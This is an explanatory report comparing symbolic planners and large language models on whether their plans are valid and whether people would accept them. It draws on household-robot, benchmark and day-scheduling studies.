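# Why people reject valid plans, and whether language models plan closer to what people want

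## Plans, planners and what counts as a valid plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action in advance. A planning program takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The field goes back to robotics research around 1970, and its standard test problems involve lifts, delivery trucks, planetary rovers and stacks of blocks. For most of the field's history, the programs were symbolic planners, which search a formal model of states and actions. In the 2020s, researchers also began asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write plans directly.

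Planning researchers call a plan *valid* if it passes an exact test of whether it reaches its goal. A valid plan may still be one that nobody wants. For example, a household robot told to clear a worktop may do so by putting a knife on the toaster. In this report, a plan is *acceptable* if the person it is for would agree to have it carried out.

### The classical planning problem

Classical planning, the simplest and most studied version of the problem, makes four strong assumptions: the planner knows everything about the starting situation, only its own actions change anything, it takes those actions one at a time, and each has a single predictable result.

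A state is a set of facts true at some moment, such as that the truck and the package are both in Paris. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it. It also has add effects, the facts it makes true, and delete effects, the facts it makes false. Every other fact stays the same. The goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state, whatever else is true in it.

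Most researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same tasks at the International Planning Competition. A PDDL problem usually comes in two files. The domain file declares the types of object, the possible relations between them and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain file can serve thousands of tasks. In a delivery domain, the action of driving a truck might look like this:

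```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

The question marks introduce variables. The action applies to any truck and any two cities, if the truck is at the first city and a road connects it to the second. Afterwards the truck is at the second city and no longer at the first. Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the goal is the single fact that the package is in London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Loading deletes the fact that the package is in Paris and adds the fact that it is in the truck. Driving moves the truck to London. Unloading puts the package in London, so the state now contains the goal.

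### Valid plans and optimal plans

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a valid plan. A planning task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function γ that gives the state resulting from an action wherever that action is applicable, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. A plan a₁, …, a_T is executable if each action a_t is applicable in the preceding state s_{t−1}, where s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). It is valid if it is executable and the final state, s_T, is in G.

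A valid plan must meet both conditions. The sequence "drive, load, unload" fails at its second step because the truck has left the package behind in Paris. The sequence "load, drive" runs without error but doesn't reach the goal. A program called a validator, usually VAL, checks both conditions by simulating the plan one action at a time and comparing the final state with the goal. This check requires no judgment about whether the plan is sensible, and it gives the same result every time.

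If each action has a cost, the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan for the task has a lower cost. When every action has a cost of one, as in many benchmarks, the optimal plans are the shortest. Researchers distinguish optimal planning, which requires an optimal plan, from satisficing planning, where any valid plan is enough.

A plan is valid only relative to the model and goal that someone has supplied. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) reports an error in Floortile, a competition benchmark in which robots paint floor tiles. The initial state of one training task placed a robot on a tile but also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could move onto it. Any validator would have accepted a plan that drove one robot into the other, because nothing in that model forbade it. The organisers have since corrected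 the file. Validity also depends on what the goal includes. The delivery plan above leaves the truck in London. If the firm needs the truck back in Paris by evening, the plan is still valid, because the goal covers only the package. The planner can take the return journey into account only if someone adds it to the problem, either as a further goal or as a soft constraint, which a plan may violate at a stated penalty.

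### How a symbolic planner finds a plan

A task with only thirty independent facts has more than a billion possible states, so a planner cannot check them all. Most successful symbolic planners work by heuristic search. They start from the initial state, generate the states that one action can produce, pick one to continue from, and repeat until they reach a goal state. They make this choice with a heuristic, a function that estimates the remaining cost from any state to the goal.

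The best-known method, A\* search, always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the lowest known cost of reaching it and the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. An admissible heuristic never overestimates, and with one, A\* is certain to return an optimal plan if any plan exists. Pereira and colleagues describe an admissible heuristic, 2W + R + F, for a lift that takes passengers to their floors. W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of floors, excluding the current one, where the lift must still stop. If the lift is on the ground floor and one passenger is waiting on the second floor to go to the fifth, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The true cost is also 4, because the plan has four actions (move, board, move, leave).

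A language model wrote that formula. Pereira and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics, along with proofs that the heuristics were admissible. A separate proof checker verified the proofs, and a conventional algorithm did the search. Their system found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. So a language model can help with planning without writing the plan, and the plans are then still guaranteed to be valid.

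General-purpose planners derive their heuristics from the problem description alone. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) describes LAMA, a configuration of Fast Downward, the planner that many studies use as a baseline. LAMA first runs quick, greedy searches that follow the lowest heuristic estimates. Once it has a plan, it uses the remaining time to search more carefully for one with a lower total action cost.

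This procedure does not use the meanings of names. "Toaster" and "shelf" are labels that occur in different facts, and replacing every label with a random string would leave the planning problem unchanged. The planner compares plans by cost, so if two actions have the same cost, it has no basis for ranking one above the other.

### How a language model produces a plan

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage one word or word fragment at a time. When used as a planner, it takes a problem written in PDDL or ordinary prose and writes out a plan. Recent models first write a long passage of reasoning about the problem. In this reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often adopts a textbook strategy for Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. It puts every block on the table, then builds the required stacks.

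A language model can write an action whose preconditions don't hold, and it can fail to find a plan when one exists. Studies therefore check its plans with a validator.

The wording of a problem matters when a language model does the planning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into two jobs: knowing which actions are available and what they do, and choosing and ordering actions so that none undoes the work of another. Valmeekam and colleagues credit language models with very broad knowledge for the first job but found them poor at the second. Symbolic planners are good at the second job but need a person to do the first by writing a model of the actions and their effects.

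An experimenter can measure how much a language model relies on familiar words by changing only the words. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks several times, replacing a growing share of the relation and action names with meaningless tokens. The shortest plan for each task stayed the same. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names and 40% with every name replaced. With names replaced, it wrote more malformed or inapplicable actions, but it never declined to answer. The sample is small and the error ranges of the two figures just overlap, but the direction agrees with larger studies.

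### How often language models' plans are valid

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues tested the GPT models then available on problems like the competition's and checked the plans with VAL. GPT-4, the best of them, averaged about 12% valid plans. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks it reached about 34%, and people who attempted such problems did much better. When the experimenters replaced the names with misleading ones, GPT-4's score with one worked example fell to 4.3%, and with random names it fell to 2%. By early 2025 results had improved. Goebel and Zips ran nine newer models on 93 competition problems, and the best two solved 63.4%. Fast Downward solved all but two of the 93.

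The strongest current evidence comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. The tasks are far harder than those of 2023, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects.

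| Planner or model | Solved, original names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (symbolic) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (symbolic) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that language models cannot produce valid plans no longer fits these numbers. The lead of 11 tasks is less certain, because it rests on single attempts and varies by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in Childsnack, a sandwich-making domain, but 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31 in the planetary rover domain. The safer reading is that the two perform about equally, and only in satisficing planning. For optimal plans, Corrêa and colleagues still give classical planners a decisive advantage. The symbolic planners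 also need far less hardware. They ran on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

Every language model that had solved any tasks with the original names solved fewer with random ones, with losses ranging from 14 tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 64 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the remaining success could still come from memory. In four of the eight domains, Gemini's written reasoning identified the disguised domain from its structure, for instance by inferring that a grid with pushable boxes must be the puzzle Sokoban. But Gemini solved only seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it never named, so recognition cannot account for most of its success. Meaningful names therefore help the best models plan, but these models can solve most of the tasks without them.

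Other recent tests give lower figures. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), in a version that covers models of 2026, reports success rates of 54% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52% for GPT 6 Sol and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks whose shortest plans average under ten actions. Corrêa and colleagues report 68% for the same Gemini model, on tasks with much longer plans. The way the problems were presented may explain part of the gap. Three of the four prompt types described the problem in prose, and across all eight models the PDDL prompt produced valid plans 58% of the time, against 16% for prose without an example. Armony and colleagues also discarded 5,479 of 16,000 expected plans because the output was missing or unreadable, which makes their rates hard to compare with those of other studies.

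Language models also have trouble acting step by step and recognising when a task has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues posed 50 tasks in prose, each based on a PDDL model that the language models were not shown. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write the whole plan in advance. When the models had to act step by step, and one inapplicable action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. A symbolic planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state without finding the goal. Some of the four models tested were weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current systems may do better.

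All of these studies measure validity. Corrêa and colleagues score a valid plan of 300 steps the same as one of 30, and nobody was asked to choose between two valid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks are therefore no evidence about whether a language model's plans are more acceptable than a symbolic planner's.

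## Why a valid plan can be one that people reject

The knife on the toaster comes from an experiment on planning for household robots. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine a language model's broad knowledge with a symbolic planner's guarantees. GPT-4 wrote a PDDL model of a household, and the planner Fast Downward used it to find plans. Nearly all of the plans were valid, but some contained actions that few people would choose.

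### The experiment

GPT-4 wrote the household model one action at a time. For each of the robot's 22 skills, such as opening a fridge or slicing food, GPT-4 received a short description of the action, two examples from Blocksworld and a growing list of predicates. Predicates are the relations used to state facts in the model, such as one object being on another. Graduate students who knew PDDL then found 53 errors in the household model, mostly missing or wrong preconditions and effects. GPT-4 corrected all of them after the students described them in plain English.

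The planning test used 27 household tasks and 21 parcel-delivery tasks. GPT-4 translated each instruction into a PDDL goal, and the planner Fast Downward searched for a plan. GPT-4 also wrote plans itself, first without help and then with up to eight rounds of feedback from the validator VAL. On the household tasks, the average success rates were 95% for Fast Downward, 15% for GPT-4 alone and 48% for GPT-4 with feedback. On the delivery tasks, they were 100%, 0% and 33%. Fast Downward failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal.

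The two low household figures date from May 2023, well before the results of Corrêa and colleagues, and are a poor guide to current models.

Guan and colleagues noticed two differences between the planners' plans that the success rates do not capture. Fast Downward's plans occasionally had the robot do something physically possible but odd, such as putting a knife it was not using on a toaster. GPT-4's plans rarely contained such actions, which the researchers took as a sign that language models know preferences people leave unstated. The researchers had also added ordering requests to some instructions, such as taking the fork first and the knife last. Fast Downward never received these requests because the predicates in its planning model could not express them. GPT-4's plans always followed the requested order, even when the plans were invalid.

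The evidence for both observations is thin because it rests on the researchers' own reading of the plans. They reported no count of odd actions for either planner, and no users rated the plans. Unlike the knife example, the orderings were stated in the instruction, so a plan that follows them is not evidence about unstated preferences.

The comparison is also weak because most of GPT-4's household plans were invalid, and an invalid plan can avoid an awkward choice by breaking a rule. In one published example, the robot starts with a mug in its gripper and has to make mashed potato. In GPT-4's first plan, the robot opens the fridge and picks up the potato without putting the mug down. Fast Downward could not have returned that plan, because picking something up requires an empty gripper. Its plan would have had to put the mug somewhere first, possibly somewhere strange.

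In another published plan, the robot lays the table and then goes back to close the fridge and the dishwasher, although the instruction didn't require it. GPT-4 may have copied this from the prompt, which included a worked example that ended with the robot closing a fridge.

The observation about Fast Downward is on firmer ground, because it follows from how a symbolic planner works.

### One knife, one plate and three plans

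Suppose a robot with one gripper is standing at a kitchen counter, holding a knife. A plate and a toaster are on the counter, and a closed drawer is below it. The owner asks the robot to bring the plate to the table, so the only goal is that the plate is on the table. The gripper holds one object at a time and must be empty before the robot can open or pick up anything. The robot cannot lift a plate that has something on it. Every action adds 1 to a plan's total, and lower totals are better.

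| Where the knife ends up | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| On the toaster | Put knife on toaster, pick up plate, go to table, put plate on table | 4 |
| On the counter | Put knife on counter, pick up plate, go to table, put plate on table | 4 |
| In the drawer | Put knife on counter, open drawer, pick up knife, put knife in drawer, pick up plate, go to table, put plate on table | 7 |

All three plans are valid. In the model that Guan and colleagues used, small appliances such as blenders count as receptacles, so the robot can put things in or on them. The same rule presumably covers toasters, which would make putting a knife on one a valid step.

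No valid plan costs less than 4, because the robot must empty its gripper, pick up the plate, walk to the table and put the plate down. The toaster plan and the counter plan are therefore both optimal, and the planner returns whichever one its search reaches first. That can depend on an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the objects in a file, which would explain why the odd actions turned up only occasionally. The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. If putting something on the toaster cost 1.1 instead of 1, the planner would choose the counter plan.

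The drawer plan loses for a different reason: it costs 3 more than an optimal plan. The three extra actions are opening the drawer, picking the knife up again and putting it away, and none of them brings the plate closer to the table. Reordering a file or slightly changing the costs will therefore not help. The owner would need to add a penalty of more than 3 for leaving the knife out. A satisficing planner could in principle return the drawer plan, but its search also favours states that seem close to the goal. Both kinds of planner are therefore biased against any tidying, checking or careful handling that takes extra actions and is not part of the goal.

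*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that robots that learn from rewards can have this bias too. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and the reward shrinks with each step, it learns to take as few steps as possible. With a discount of 10% per step, reaching the goal after seven steps is worth 27% less than after four.

### Why the owner might say no

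Suppose the owner sees the toaster plan and rejects it. The objection could have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The stated goal may be missing a fact, as it was when the delivery firm needed its truck back in Paris. Perhaps the owner wanted the plate on the table and the knife in the drawer, but mentioned only the plate. *Goal Alignment* (2023) expresses this as G^H ⊆ G\*, where G^H is the goal the person stated and G\* is the goal the person has. A validator given only G^H therefore accepts too many plans. Adding the missing fact makes both four-action plans invalid and the drawer plan the optimal valid one.

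Planning researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. They observed that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good" and proposed a type of rule called *restore*. If a condition covered by such a rule was true before the robot started, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. In the kitchen, a restore rule for closed drawers would add closing the drawer as an eighth action in the drawer plan. The rule would not determine where the knife belongs, because the knife started in the gripper and has no earlier place to return to.

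Sometimes nobody can add a missing fact to a planning model because the model has no predicate for it. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a robot that packs items into boxes and whose model cannot express that an item is not fragile. Similarly, an owner who wants knives kept off hot surfaces cannot add this to the goal if the model does not represent heat.

Even a complete goal covers only the final state. To open the drawer, the robot must first put the knife down, and it can put it on either the counter or the toaster. Either choice gives a seven-action plan, and both plans end in exactly the same state, with the plate on the table and the knife in the drawer. If someone is making toast while the knife is on the toaster, the owner has good reason to object, but no fact about the final state distinguishes the two plans.

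In this case, the problem lacks a condition on the states along the way. Weld and Etzioni called such a condition *dont-disturb*: a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, whenever C holds in the initial state s₀, it also holds in every later state s₁, …, s_T. A restore rule constrains only s_T. Weld and Etzioni gave dont-disturb rules priority over the owner's instructions, and those instructions priority over restore rules. Under a dont-disturb rule, a software agent told to free up disk space must refuse if the only way to do so is to delete irreplaceable files. The request to take the fork first and the knife last is also about how the goal is reached, since the same cutlery ends up on the table in any sequence.

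A plan can also follow all of the owner's rules and still be a poor choice, because its cost measures the wrong thing. Suppose the owner doesn't mind a knife on the counter but will have to put it away later. That takes three actions: opening the drawer, picking up the knife and putting it in. The model's cost includes only the robot's actions. If one action by the owner counts as much as w actions by the robot, the counter plan costs 4 + 3w and the drawer plan costs 7. Neither total includes closing the drawer, which somebody has to do in both cases. The costs are equal when w = 1, and the drawer plan is better whenever the owner's effort counts for more than the robot's. According to Weld and Etzioni, most of the research on plan quality up to 1994 had looked for ways to reach several goals with fewer actions, which would not help this owner.

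Owners also want different things. A cook who is about to slice bread wants the knife on the counter, while the parent of a toddler wants it in the drawer. Both are reasonable, and a robot that knows what most people want still can't tell which of them it is working for. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024), the robot knows the task but not the user's preferences, so it has to ask about them.

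But telling the robot may not be enough if a learned model chooses its actions. *RobotValues* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on household situations where human values conflict. The models favored some values by default and had trouble following explicit instructions to prioritize a different one. A robot using such a model might keep putting the knife in the drawer after the cook had asked it not to.

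Finally, the goal, the conditions and the costs may all be correct while the owner is mistaken about the robot. An owner who does not realise that the robot needs an empty gripper to open a drawer would expect a plan of five actions: open the drawer, put the knife in, pick up the plate, go to the table and put the plate down. The actual drawer plan looks clumsy because the robot lays the knife on the counter and then picks it up again. The owner might reject it even though it does everything they want. Telling the owner about the gripper might solve this problem, but changing the goal or the costs would not.

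### The objection that this is only bad modelling

Many rejected plans solve the problem the planner was given, but that problem left out something the owner cared about, such as the knife. Once the owner has complained about the toaster, an engineer can usually fix that complaint with a line or two of PDDL. A planning engineer could therefore blame the problem description rather than the planner, but this objection matters only if someone could have written those lines in advance.

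The problem arose in the 2023 experiment even though experts had corrected the PDDL model. They judged the model by whether it correctly described what the robot could do, and by that standard it had no known errors left. It allowed a knife to rest on a toaster because that is physically possible. The rule that small appliances are receptacles was also needed, because in the household that Guan and colleagues modelled, the robot has to put food in a blender before it can mash it. Deleting the rule would have kept the knife off the toaster, but it would also have prevented the robot from making mashed potato.

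A complete specification would be very large, even if it covered only where the robot may leave things. A kitchen with 30 movable objects and 20 places to put them has 600 combinations of object and place. General rules such as "leave nothing on an appliance" would cover many of them, but the rules need exceptions, since bread does go in the toaster. The right answer also depends on circumstances, such as whether the toaster is on, whether someone is about to use the knife and whether a child is in the room. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances would turn the 600 combinations into more than 600,000 cases. Most of the circumstances will make no difference to most objects, but someone has to work out which ones matter for which objects.

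The specification would also have to cover how the robot handles things. For their 2024 study, Guan and colleagues collected 175 videos covering 51 household tasks and built 114 test cases in which a robot, or a person imitating one with a grabber tool, reached the goal in an undesirable way. They mention a robot that hands someone scissors points first, one that forces open a cabinet door and may damage the hinge, and one that moves a dripping spoon away from a jar of pasta sauce. They contrast such tasks with Go, whose rules people can write down in full, and consider it intractable to anticipate and state everything that matters for household robots.

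Owners know their own preferences best, but most do not know PDDL, so they would struggle to write them down formally. A language model can translate a PDDL model into ordinary English, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiment, but even then Guan and colleagues expected users to miss some constraints until they saw a finished plan.

Some preferences that people state in advance turn out to be irrelevant. *Preference-Guided Planning* (2018) compared preferences stated before planning began with preferences that the planner asked for during its search. On average, the planner used the ones stated in advance at least 20% less often. A preference stated in advance may concern a situation that the search never reaches, or it may recommend what the planner would have done anyway. A person could also state many preferences and still leave out one that matters to the plan.

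An expert could write the PDDL but does not know the household. *How to Raise a Robot* (2023), a paper on assistive robots, describes the process of adapting symbolic systems to a broad range of situations as still "very manual". The expert would have to repeat some of that work for each owner. Weld and Etzioni similarly argued that if a robot's safety depends on hand-engineered reactions, and users have different notions of harm, someone has to re-engineer the robot for each user.

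Even a complete specification could be hard to use. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world by how good it is. The planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any plan that reaches the goal, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Partly for this reason, they chose simpler rules, even though these rules could express less.

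An incomplete model can also exclude plans that people would welcome. In the kitchen model, the robot cannot lift a plate with something on it, so a validator would reject a plan in which the robot lays the knife on the plate and carries both to the table. An owner who is about to eat might want that plan. *Herding the Crowd* (2013), which is about software that helps online workers make plans for a client, warns that the plan the client wants may look wrong in the software's incomplete model. It therefore limits the software to giving advice, which the workers can ignore.

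The bad-modelling objection is therefore right about individual cases but provides no way to prevent the next one. It also does not apply when the owner has a false belief about the robot, because that mistake is not in the planner's model.

*Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) instead accepts that the specification will be incomplete, and proposes that the planner return a set of different plans for the user to choose from. In the kitchen, the owner would see the toaster, counter and drawer plans together and could rule out the toaster without having thought of it beforehand. The set has to stay small because finding even one plan can take a lot of computation, and people have trouble comparing many plans at once.

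This approach relies on people often being able to recognise a bad plan that they would not have thought to forbid. There is some evidence that language models can do this too. In the 2024 study, Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the 114 undesirable cases, and it correctly located and explained the fault in 110 of them. They caution that this was not a rigorous test, because the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out the relevant events. When GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, judged frames from the videos, it caught 69% of the faults. It also criticised about 94% of the videos that showed satisfactory behaviour, mostly for things that had not happened. These results are from January 2024, and newer models may well interpret videos more accurately. GPT-4V's false alarms also came mainly from misreading the videos, a problem that does not arise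 when a plan is written out as a list of actions.

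## Whether language models supply the preferences nobody states

Guan and colleagues suggested that language models have learned preferences people leave unstated, such as keeping knives off toasters. The argument is that human text records how people usually do things, and a language model trained on that text reproduces those habits when it plans. Because people want plans that follow these habits, a language model's plans should fit unstated preferences better than those of a symbolic planner, which has only the formal problem to work from.

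Each step could fail. Text may leave out the habits that matter, a model may learn a habit but not apply it, and a person may want something unusual. The conclusion only compares language models with planners that have no information about unstated preferences, so it could hold even if a language model gets many of those preferences wrong.

### Whether text records what people usually do

People rarely write down what everyone already knows, so texts mention ordinary facts less often, and unusual ones more often, than their frequency in life would suggest. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats the well-known example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". A model that learned only from such frequencies would rate murder as more common than breathing.

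This is a problem for the toaster case. Few texts mention somebody putting a knife down on a counter, and hardly any would mention somebody keeping it off the toaster. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that models correctly rate impossible events as improbable because those events are almost absent from text. Models find it harder to tell unlikely events from likely ones, because people write about unlikely events at length. A knife on a toaster is unlikely but possible, so it belongs to the harder group.

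Larger models overcome some of this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. PaLM and GPT-3, which were very large for their time, did significantly better than smaller models and came closer to human judgments. But the test covers only one simple kind of fact, and knowing an object's usual colour is very different from knowing where a knife should go.

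Reporting bias may be weaker in recipes, manuals and household advice, because they exist to spell out routines, but people still skip steps when they describe a task. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) uses 2,821 descriptions of household activities, each paired with a step-by-step program written by a person. One example describes throwing away a newspaper as taking it from the living room table and tossing it, without mentioning a bin. A model trained on text therefore has a lot of information about human habits, but that information has gaps, and the most obvious habits may be the least well documented.

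### Whether language models reproduce those habits

Researchers can test this by having language models generate ordinary days and comparing them with surveys of how people spend their time. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) did this with simulated people whose actions a language model chose. Without survey data, the simulated people spent much of the day on biological needs and almost no time working. Adding data on demographics and time use made their daily routines substantially more realistic.

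In the version without survey data, each action made sense by itself, but the days did not resemble people's real days. The agents chose their actions by reasoning about needs, which may have pushed work out of the day. A model given a list of events to schedule might do better.

Other researchers have also turned to surveys for timing. In *GenWorld* (2026), a simulated city, a policy derived from a language model decides what each resident does and in what order, such as going to the gym after work. The start times and durations come from a national time-use survey, because the designers regard unrealistic timing as common when a language model does all the scheduling. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote accounts of people's daily trips and had mixed results against statistical models, which had the advantage of being fitted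 to a household travel survey. The language model received no such training.

Habits also help less when a task is unusual. In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) collected plans from people and from GPT-3 for 28 goals, from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof. One group of people planned freely. A second group could not use the noun that had appeared most often in the first group's answers to each goal, and a third could not use any noun that had appeared in them. GPT-3 worked under the same three conditions. Other people then scored the plans from 1 to 7 without knowing their source.

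People's plans scored higher in every condition, and their lead grew as the bans removed the familiar solutions. GPT-3 also fell further behind when the goal was unusual. These results are consistent with a model that had learned common solutions and had trouble when those were unavailable. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about them.

Collins and colleagues also built a hybrid system that used a language model to translate a request into PDDL and a symbolic planner to solve it. They tested it on stacking objects and scored it only on whether it succeeded, so nobody rated its plans against those of a language model alone.

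### The day-planning study

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of planner is *Human-Centered Planning* (Li, Kamra and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at Meta used both to schedule a person's day. The input is a list of events, such as meals, meetings and errands, each with any constraints the person has stated. A constraint can restrict an event's clock time ("before 14:00"), its duration ("under 90 minutes") or its place in the order ("after lunch"). The planner returns a start and end time for every event.

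Their symbolic planner is a scheduler. It represents the start and end of each event as points in a network and the constraints as links between them, and works out the earliest and latest possible time for each point. If some constraints contradict each other, it loosens them or drops them. It then searches for an arrangement with no overlaps. Usually many arrangements would do, and the scheduler picks the one in which the last event finishes as early as possible. For a set of events E, it minimises

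max end_e, over all events e in E,

subject to the stated constraints. This rule would suit a workshop that wants to clear its orders. Applied to a person's day, it packs everything into the morning.

The language-model planner received a prompt containing the same list and one worked example of a day. A separate program checked each plan for broken constraints, missing events and overlaps, and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. The system kept the attempt with the fewest errors. Li and colleagues call this procedure self-reflection, although the checking program finds the errors, not the model.

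They published the schedules for one invented person, whose list put lunch after work and before 14:00, and dinner after meditation and before 19:30.

| Event | Symbolic scheduler | GPT-4 with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 7:00–7:30 | 6:00–7:00 |
| Breakfast | 7:30–8:00 | 7:00–8:00 |
| Work | 8:00–8:30 | 10:00–12:00 |
| Lunch | 8:30–9:00 | 13:00–14:00 |
| Conflict resolution meeting | 9:00–10:00 | 9:00–10:00 |
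| Meditation | 10:00–10:30 | 17:30–17:45 |
| Dinner | 10:30–11:00 | 18:00–19:30 |
| Networking event | 11:00–12:00 | 19:30–21:30 |
| Project update | 12:00–13:00 | 12:00–13:00 |
| Update résumé | 13:00–13:30 | 8:00–9:00 |

The scheduler puts this person's lunch at 8:30 and dinner at 10:30 in the morning, and the day's events end by 13:30. Both meals satisfy the stated constraints, but meditation breaks its limit of less than 15 minutes. The scheduler loosens conflicting constraints in steps of 15 minutes, so it may have raised that limit to fit a minimum length of half an hour.

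GPT-4 needed the error check to produce its schedule. Its first attempt left out the conflict resolution meeting, which had a fixed time, and added two hours of "free time" that nobody had requested.

To score planners on a larger scale, Li and colleagues surveyed four people about their routines and had ChatGPT generate similar events, which they combined into 100 synthetic personas. They measured correctness as the average of five shares: events included, events that do not overlap, and duration, order and clock-time constraints met. For unstated preferences, they wrote their own list of common-sense expectations. For example, breakfast should end before 11:00 and take less than an hour, and a film night should start after 17:00 and last at least 90 minutes. They then counted how often each planner violated these expectations.

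On the synthetic data, GPT-4 with self-reflection scored slightly lower than the scheduler for correctness (97.09% compared with 99.06%) but violated fewer than half as many of the common-sense expectations (12.80% compared with 29.39%).

The researchers then recruited designers, engineers and other researchers to plan their own days, which yielded 40 usable sessions of about 15 minutes each. Participants entered their events, ran both planners, asked for changes through a chatbot and said whether they liked the final plans. They gave the language-model planner 31 positive ratings out of 44 (70.5%) and the symbolic planner 17 out of 42 (40.5%). If each rating were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 10 to 50 percentage points, so the language model's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

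Participants made 113 requests during the sessions. Li and colleagues sorted them into three types and recorded how people rated each planner's handling of them.

| Type of request | Example | Number | Positive, language-model planner | Positive, symbolic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | "shorten my lunch to 30 minutes" | 59 | 36 | 24 |
| Open-ended | "schedule meal breaks" | 40 | 29 | 18 |
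| Complex | "I want at least 5 minutes between events" | 14 | 7 | 5 |

### What the day-planning study shows

Li and colleagues say the language model did better because it can handle vague requests and infer missing constraints. Their results partly support this, but much of the difference comes from how the symbolic planner was designed.

The scheduler puts dinner early because its objective is to finish early. Moving dinner to 18:00 would make the last event end five hours later, so the scheduler will avoid it unless a constraint rules out the morning. A different objective, such as spreading events over the day, would not have had this effect. The drawer plan in the kitchen lost for a similar reason.

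The early lunch has a different cause. If the person updated the résumé at 8:30 and ate lunch at 13:00 instead, every constraint that the original schedule satisfied would still hold, and the day would still end at 13:30. The two schedules are therefore tied, like the toaster and counter plans. The search considers events with tighter deadlines first, which may be why it placed lunch early. A rule that broke ties in favour of usual mealtimes would have corrected the lunch time without worsening the objective, but correcting dinner would require a new constraint or a new objective.

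Li and colleagues also tested an extended version of the scheduler, in which GPT-3.5 suggested typical start and end times for each event. The scheduler added these to the person's own constraints wherever the two did not conflict. The table includes this version's scores on both the synthetic personas and the events the 40 participants had entered.

| Planner | Correctness, synthetic | Violations, synthetic | Correctness, real users | Violations, real users |
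|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 99.06% | 29.39% | 98.06% | 24.58% |
| Scheduler with borrowed constraints | 98.79% | 19.11% | 97.27% | 15.70% |
| GPT-4 with self-reflection | 97.09% | 12.80% | 95.49% | 14.06% |

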